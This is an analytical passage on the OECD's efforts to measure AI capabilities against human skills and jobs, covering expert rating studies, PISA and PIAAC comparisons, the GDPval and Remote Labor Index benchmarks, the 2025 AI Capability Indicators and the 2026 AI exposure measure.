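The 50% and 25% scores do not establish whether AI could move the patient. In the example, the machine lacks the necessary dexterity, and extra mobility does not make up for that. Another rater could arrive at the same 50% with shortfalls that hardly matter for the task. The calculation gives every capability equal weight, which Kalamova acknowledges is simplistic, and it ignores how well the capabilities work together. A machine with a low score may still succeed by doing the job differently, as a motorised hoist does when it lifts a patient without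 anything like human hands.

The experts doubted that AI met the job requirements in any of the broad capability areas. They rated it highest on language understanding, recognising known patterns and mobility, and lowest on social and emotional abilities. The results resembled those of July for some tasks but differed for others. Four of the capabilities came up in only one or two tasks, so their ratings are especially weak evidence.

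### The experts' objections and the turn to O*NET

The experts liked the idea of comparing AI's capabilities with a job's requirements, but most found the McKinsey categories vague. The published scale gives web crawl results as an example of the lowest level of "natural language generation", although this is information retrieval. It also lists detecting objects, light and temperature as examples of both basic sensory perception and basic social and emotional sensing, apparently by mistake.

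The experts also had trouble with the levels, because few levels had a concrete example like the egg and the meaning of "human-like" was unclear. They recommended using at least five levels with clear thresholds and leaving the word "human" out of the labels. They were also unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or only as far as the task required, and whether "better" meant faster or more accurate. Many ended up answering "Don't know" to the question about AI's level, and the team left those answers out of the calculation.

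Some experts also held people and machines to different standards. They expected more social skill from a human nurse or cosmetologist than from a robot, since customers make allowances for a machine. This raised the requirement for humans and made AI look further behind, even where it might have done the practical part of the task equally well.

After the two studies, the project stopped using occupational tasks to measure AI directly. To rate AI on a complex task, experts had to judge each capability the task requires and how those capabilities combine, and they found both difficult. For its next scales, the team turned to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which illustrates levels of ability with specific example tasks. Such examples could help computer scientists and job analysts place AI and a job's requirements on the same scale. The team still planned to use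 occupational tasks to study how jobs might change when people work with AI.

### Judging finished work

By 2023, researchers were testing language models on written professional exams, and GPT-4 had passed American exams in law and accounting. Tests of practical work came later, with two benchmarks in 2025 covering work done on a computer. Both still rely on human judges, but the judges examine finished work instead of predicting what AI could produce.

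*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and by people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of the comparisons.

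When Patwardhan and colleagues cut task instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The OECD's raters, by contrast, tended to give higher ratings to tasks with short descriptions. If the short descriptions made those tasks look easier, they shifted the ratings in the opposite direction to the change in GPT-5's performance.

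*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

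The choice of tasks made a large difference. GPT-5 beat the human professional in 39% of the GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Judges agreed 94% of the time on the Remote Labor Index and 71% of the time on GDPval, partly because nearly all the AI work on the Remote Labor Index failed, and it is easy to agree on an empty file or an eight-second video that should last eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

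The results have risen quickly since then. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from having a second agent criticise the work and the first revise it. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

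Results still depend on the work and the standard used to judge it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index resemble the OECD's e-mail, flyer and design tasks. Both benchmarks exclude physical work, so neither tests whether a machine can move a stroke patient, wave hair or weld aluminium. GDPval covers nursing, but one nurse among its experts describes tasks that called for clinical accuracy and "professional formatting".

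## Direct tests of AI and the plan to track it against human skills

Volume 2 contains one check of the experts' ratings against a working AI system. In 2023 the OECD commissioned AI researchers to run OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science. Experts had rated 16 of the science questions in 2022, and the team compared the average rating for those 16 with the result of GPT-3.5, the model in the first version of ChatGPT.

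### Sixteen science questions

GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly. The table counts an average rating above 50% as a prediction that AI would succeed.

| Experts' average rating | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

The experts' ratings matched GPT-3.5's results on 13 questions, one more than the 12 they would have matched by calling every question solvable. GPT-3.5 failed two of the three questions with low ratings, which suggests the experts had some insight. But three questions picked at random would include at least two of its four failures about 14% of the time.

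The three ratings that did not match were 47%, 55% and 62%, so the experts were unsure about the questions they misjudged. Difficulty may explain part of the match, because GPT-3.5 solved every question at Levels 1 and 2 and failed only on harder ones, and the experts' confidence also fell as the questions got harder. A science teacher who knew nothing about AI might have given similar ratings.

Also, the experts were rating a hypothetical system that a well-funded team had adapted to the test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model. Current techniques can solve any question that GPT-3.5 solved, so the 47% rating was too low. But where it failed, an adapted system might have succeeded. Its four failures therefore don't show whether the experts' ratings were right, even for the two questions rated 55% and 62%.

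The OECD concluded that experts "can correctly assess" the state of the art. Elliott's *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, the volume's closing chapter, also treats the match as evidence that the combined ratings are valid. Sixteen questions are too few for that conclusion. They also came from a text-based test, on which the experts disagreed much less than they did on numeracy, where a check was most needed.

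The full runs covered more questions. The reading and science results below come from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, and the mathematics results come from its *Putting AI to the test*.

| PISA subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% |
| Science | 66% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% |

Both models did better than the average student in reading and science but worse in mathematics, where students answered 51% of the tasks correctly on average. The OECD wrote that AI was quickly catching up in mathematics. A gain of five points was weak evidence for this, although later models confirmed it.

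### Forecasts for 2026

The PIAAC studies also produced forecasts for 2026, which are now due. The table shows the percentage of harder questions that most experts expected AI to be able to answer that year, with the 2021/22 ratings for comparison.

| Questions | Forecast made in 2016 | Rating in 2021/22 | Forecast made in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 68% | 100% |
| Literacy, Levels 4 and 5 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
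| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 63% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Levels 4 and 5 | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Only three experts, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, made forecasts in 2016. According to the OECD, they were the panel's most sceptical members about AI's numeracy. Their forecast of AI's performance on the hardest numeracy questions in 2026 was lower than the full panel's rating of its performance on those questions in 2016.

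In 2021 all 11 experts forecast AI's performance five years later, and the majority expected it to solve every question on both tests. The four specialists who joined in 2022 also forecast 100% for the numeracy test as a whole. The 2021 panel could not agree on AI's numeracy at the time, yet its forecast was uniform. One likely reason is that the choice between one general system and many narrow ones matters less if general systems are about to arrive. The majority rule may also hide some experts' doubts.

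The 2021 literacy forecast looks right or nearly right. GPT-4 already answered 85% of the PISA reading questions in March 2023. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 article by the project team, takes for granted that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests like PISA. The 2016 forecasters were almost certainly too cautious about hard numeracy questions.

Solving the entire numeracy test is a stricter standard, because many of its questions depend on pictures, including the one with the partly hidden bottles. To check directly whether AI can now meet it, researchers could give a 2026 model all 56 questions with their images. Taken literally, a forecast of 100% would be wrong if the model missed one question, although that model would still be far ahead of most adults.

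### From human tests to benchmarks

The AIFS team had expected the experts to draw on benchmark results when they rated test questions, but it had not planned to build its measures from those results. Elliott explains that the trials changed that plan. Experts objected that tests for people may miss the differences that matter for AI. When they described what AI could do, they tended to cite benchmarks anyway, along with the known flaws of each. Also, probably only several hundred people worldwide were qualified to rate the questions, while AI research offered potentially thousands of direct measures.

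The volume includes three studies of such measures:

- The first developed a framework for describing tests of AI. Raters used it to score a sample of benchmarks and other tests on validity, consistency and fairness.
- The second applied the framework to eight evaluation campaigns by France's national testing laboratory (LNE) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They covered language processing, computer vision and robotics.
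- The third matched major language benchmarks to the level of language competence that a person would need for the same tasks, and added an update after the release of ChatGPT.

Elliott draws mixed conclusions from this work. Many of the tests follow rigorous procedures, but they vary in quality and no common system classifies them. Researchers drop a benchmark once AI has mastered it, so a measure built on one benchmark soon stops being informative. Where human results exist for comparison, they often come from small samples or from experts.

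Elliott therefore proposed using experts and benchmarks at different stages. While a task is far too hard for AI, nobody tests systems on it, so expert judgement is the only source of evidence. Once researchers start working on the task, they publish results, and experts are needed mainly to choose and interpret them. After AI has mastered the task, researchers stop testing systems on it, and expert judgement is again the only source. Elliott expects experts to agree easily in the first and last stages and to disagree in the middle one, where they may have missed the latest results.

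The PIAAC literacy ratings fit the first part of this argument, since experts agreed most on the easiest questions. For tasks far beyond AI, the only evidence comes from a few occupational tasks, such as waving hair. Mistakes in rating tasks this hard are also the most serious, because there are no test results to correct them and a task can move from "too hard" to "under active research" before the panel meets again.

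### The plan of 2023

In the closing chapter, Elliott explained how to build the small set of measures that the project had always aimed for. Experts would develop scales in four broad domains: language, reasoning and problem solving, perception and movement, and social interaction. Each level would have example tasks that experts consistently ranked in the same order of difficulty, and the top levels would be clearly beyond current AI. Small teams of specialists would match benchmark results to the levels, and other specialists would review their work. PISA and PIAAC questions would become one supplementary source among several.

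The team would then link the scales to the US occupational database O*NET and its European counterpart ESCO, so that analysts could compare AI with job requirements. It also planned to study 25 to 100 work tasks from across the economy in detail. For each task, AI experts and job analysts would work out which activities AI could take over and what the worker would then do, first with current AI and then with what AI might plausibly achieve in 5 to 20 years.

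For education policy, Elliott groups capabilities into three kinds by how people acquire them. Schools teach basic capabilities, such as reading, to nearly everyone. Professional capabilities, such as medical reasoning or plumbing, come from later, more specialised training. People develop common capabilities, such as speaking, handling objects and everyday reasoning, largely without formal instruction. If AI advanced fastest on common capabilities, more people might need formal education to move into other work. If it advanced fastest on basic and professional capabilities, formal education might matter less for work. Elliott expects large numbers of people to lose their place in work only if AI advances quickly on all three.

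### The indicators of June 2025

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The following table draws on the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

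| Domain | Rating | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based symbolic systems, for example in logistics planning |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
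| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system has this profile. Language models reached only Level 2 in creativity, and *From PISA to AI* puts them at Level 1 in problem solving. The numeracy raters disagreed about whether to count many narrow systems, and these ratings do count them, because they take the best system in each domain. That is a reasonable way to describe a field of research, but comparing the nine ratings with a job means comparing the job with a combined system that does not exist. Combining the best abilities of several systems may be the hardest part of building one.

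The OECD is also inconsistent about what a rating means. The *Overview* requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level reliably. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of the same publication, states that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level. In the language rating, the experts placed language models on the border between Levels 2 and 3 because the models had most of the Level 3 abilities but reasoned poorly and made up facts. If the experts had required all aspects of a level, the models would have been at Level 2.

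Every rating is 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes to how it built the scales. It put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, so middle ratings were likely. A 3 in vision and a 3 in language therefore do not show that AI is equally close to people in both. The same weakness can also appear at different levels on different scales. The *Overview* notes that the knowledge scale places overcoming AI's tendency to make up facts at Level 5, while the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of knowledge at Level 3.

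### What became of the experts and the human comparison

Experts kept a large role in the indicators, although they no longer rated test questions. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped to develop the scales. They judged which benchmarks were relevant, interpreted the results and supplied the estimates for the higher levels. They also filled gaps in the benchmarks, especially for social interaction and creativity, which lack formal tests. The OECD used five levels, as recommended by the raters who had struggled with the three-level scale in 2022, but did not follow their advice to keep the word "human" out of the scale.

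Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024, some assessing the whole framework and others a single scale. After this review, the OECD acknowledged limitations including overlapping capabilities, uneven use of benchmarks and no way to treat several AI agents working together. Some scales also compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. In response, the OECD kept the indicators in beta, opened an online repository where researchers can submit tests, and promised more consistent human baselines.

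A technical report followed in November 2025. The OECD says it addresses the first feedback from computer scientists and policy makers. The report documents the nine scales and adds a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the June release.

The uneven human baselines are a loss compared with the original design. PIAAC let the OECD estimate what share of adults AI would match, even if it sometimes misstated the result. A rating of 3 in language does not correspond to any share of people. The OECD now sees PISA and PIAAC as useful for this work mainly because they can inspire new tests of AI.

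### From ratings to jobs

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper published in 2026, links the AI ratings to occupations, as planned. It compares the ratings in the nine domains with each occupation's requirements and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means that AI is close to what the occupation requires. The measure is meant to help analysts think about the next five to ten years, but it doesn't predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' decisions.

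Office and administrative work has the smallest gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives values of 2.0 for production work, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and teaching occupations, and 6.4 for community and social services.

These values reflect AI capabilities as rated in November 2024. The ratings took account of an early preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The OECD deferred the later reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1, and the AI agents released in 2025, to the next edition. In 2025 it planned a first update for early 2026. In June 2026 the OECD's project page featured the exposure measure but had no mention of new ratings.

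AI can change a lot in two years. One common measure of its progress is how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. At the doubling time of seven months that researchers had estimated by 2025, this length would grow about twelvefold between November 2024 and December 2026. The reasons given for some ratings are also out of date. For example, the experts gave language models lower ratings because they could not carry out "well-formed analytical reasoning", which the leading models of late 2026 can do.

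Some of the ratings have probably become outdated faster than others, because AI has advanced faster in language and reasoning than in manual work, as it did after the 2022 occupational study. To the extent that the index relies on the 2024 ratings, it probably overstates the gap most for jobs that are mostly reading, writing and analysis, such as much legal work. A higher AI rating in one domain would narrow the gap for every occupation that requires more than AI's old level in that domain, so the ranking of occupations could change as well as their index values.

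The OECD planned to survey a panel of experts every month between updates, starting in 2026. The surveys would ask about key statements on AI, and the panel would be modelled on one of economists at the University of Chicago. The surveys would demand far less of each expert than hours of rating test questions. Other groups of experts would study research plans to anticipate breakthroughs. The OECD also wanted to identify levels that lack good tests and begin developing new tests in 2027.

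### Calibrating AI tests to the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try a different way to restore the comparison with people. They want each level of an AI scale to correspond to the share of the world's population that could succeed at it. Two of them, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, had also contributed to the OECD's trials.

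The method starts with published questions from PISA and four other sources for which human results exist. A language model rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Because the people who took these tests don't represent the world's population, a language model then estimates how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly. It receives the question, the success rate in the original sample and a description of both populations, and must account for age, schooling and what people forget after leaving school.

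The formula *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*) converts the estimated success rate *p* into a difficulty level. If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at Level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at Level 2. If 40% of the students in a PISA sample solve a question and the model estimates that 25% of people worldwide would, the question's level is about 0.6 in base 10. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability, so that the same level represents the same rarity on every scale. On the adjusted scales, AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

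To test the method, the researchers had language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. This supports using the method within such samples, but extrapolating to the world population is harder to check because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. The models' training data may also have included published PISA results, which would make the predictions look better than they are. The study excludes questions that require images, the kind of material that caused the OECD's raters so much trouble in numeracy.
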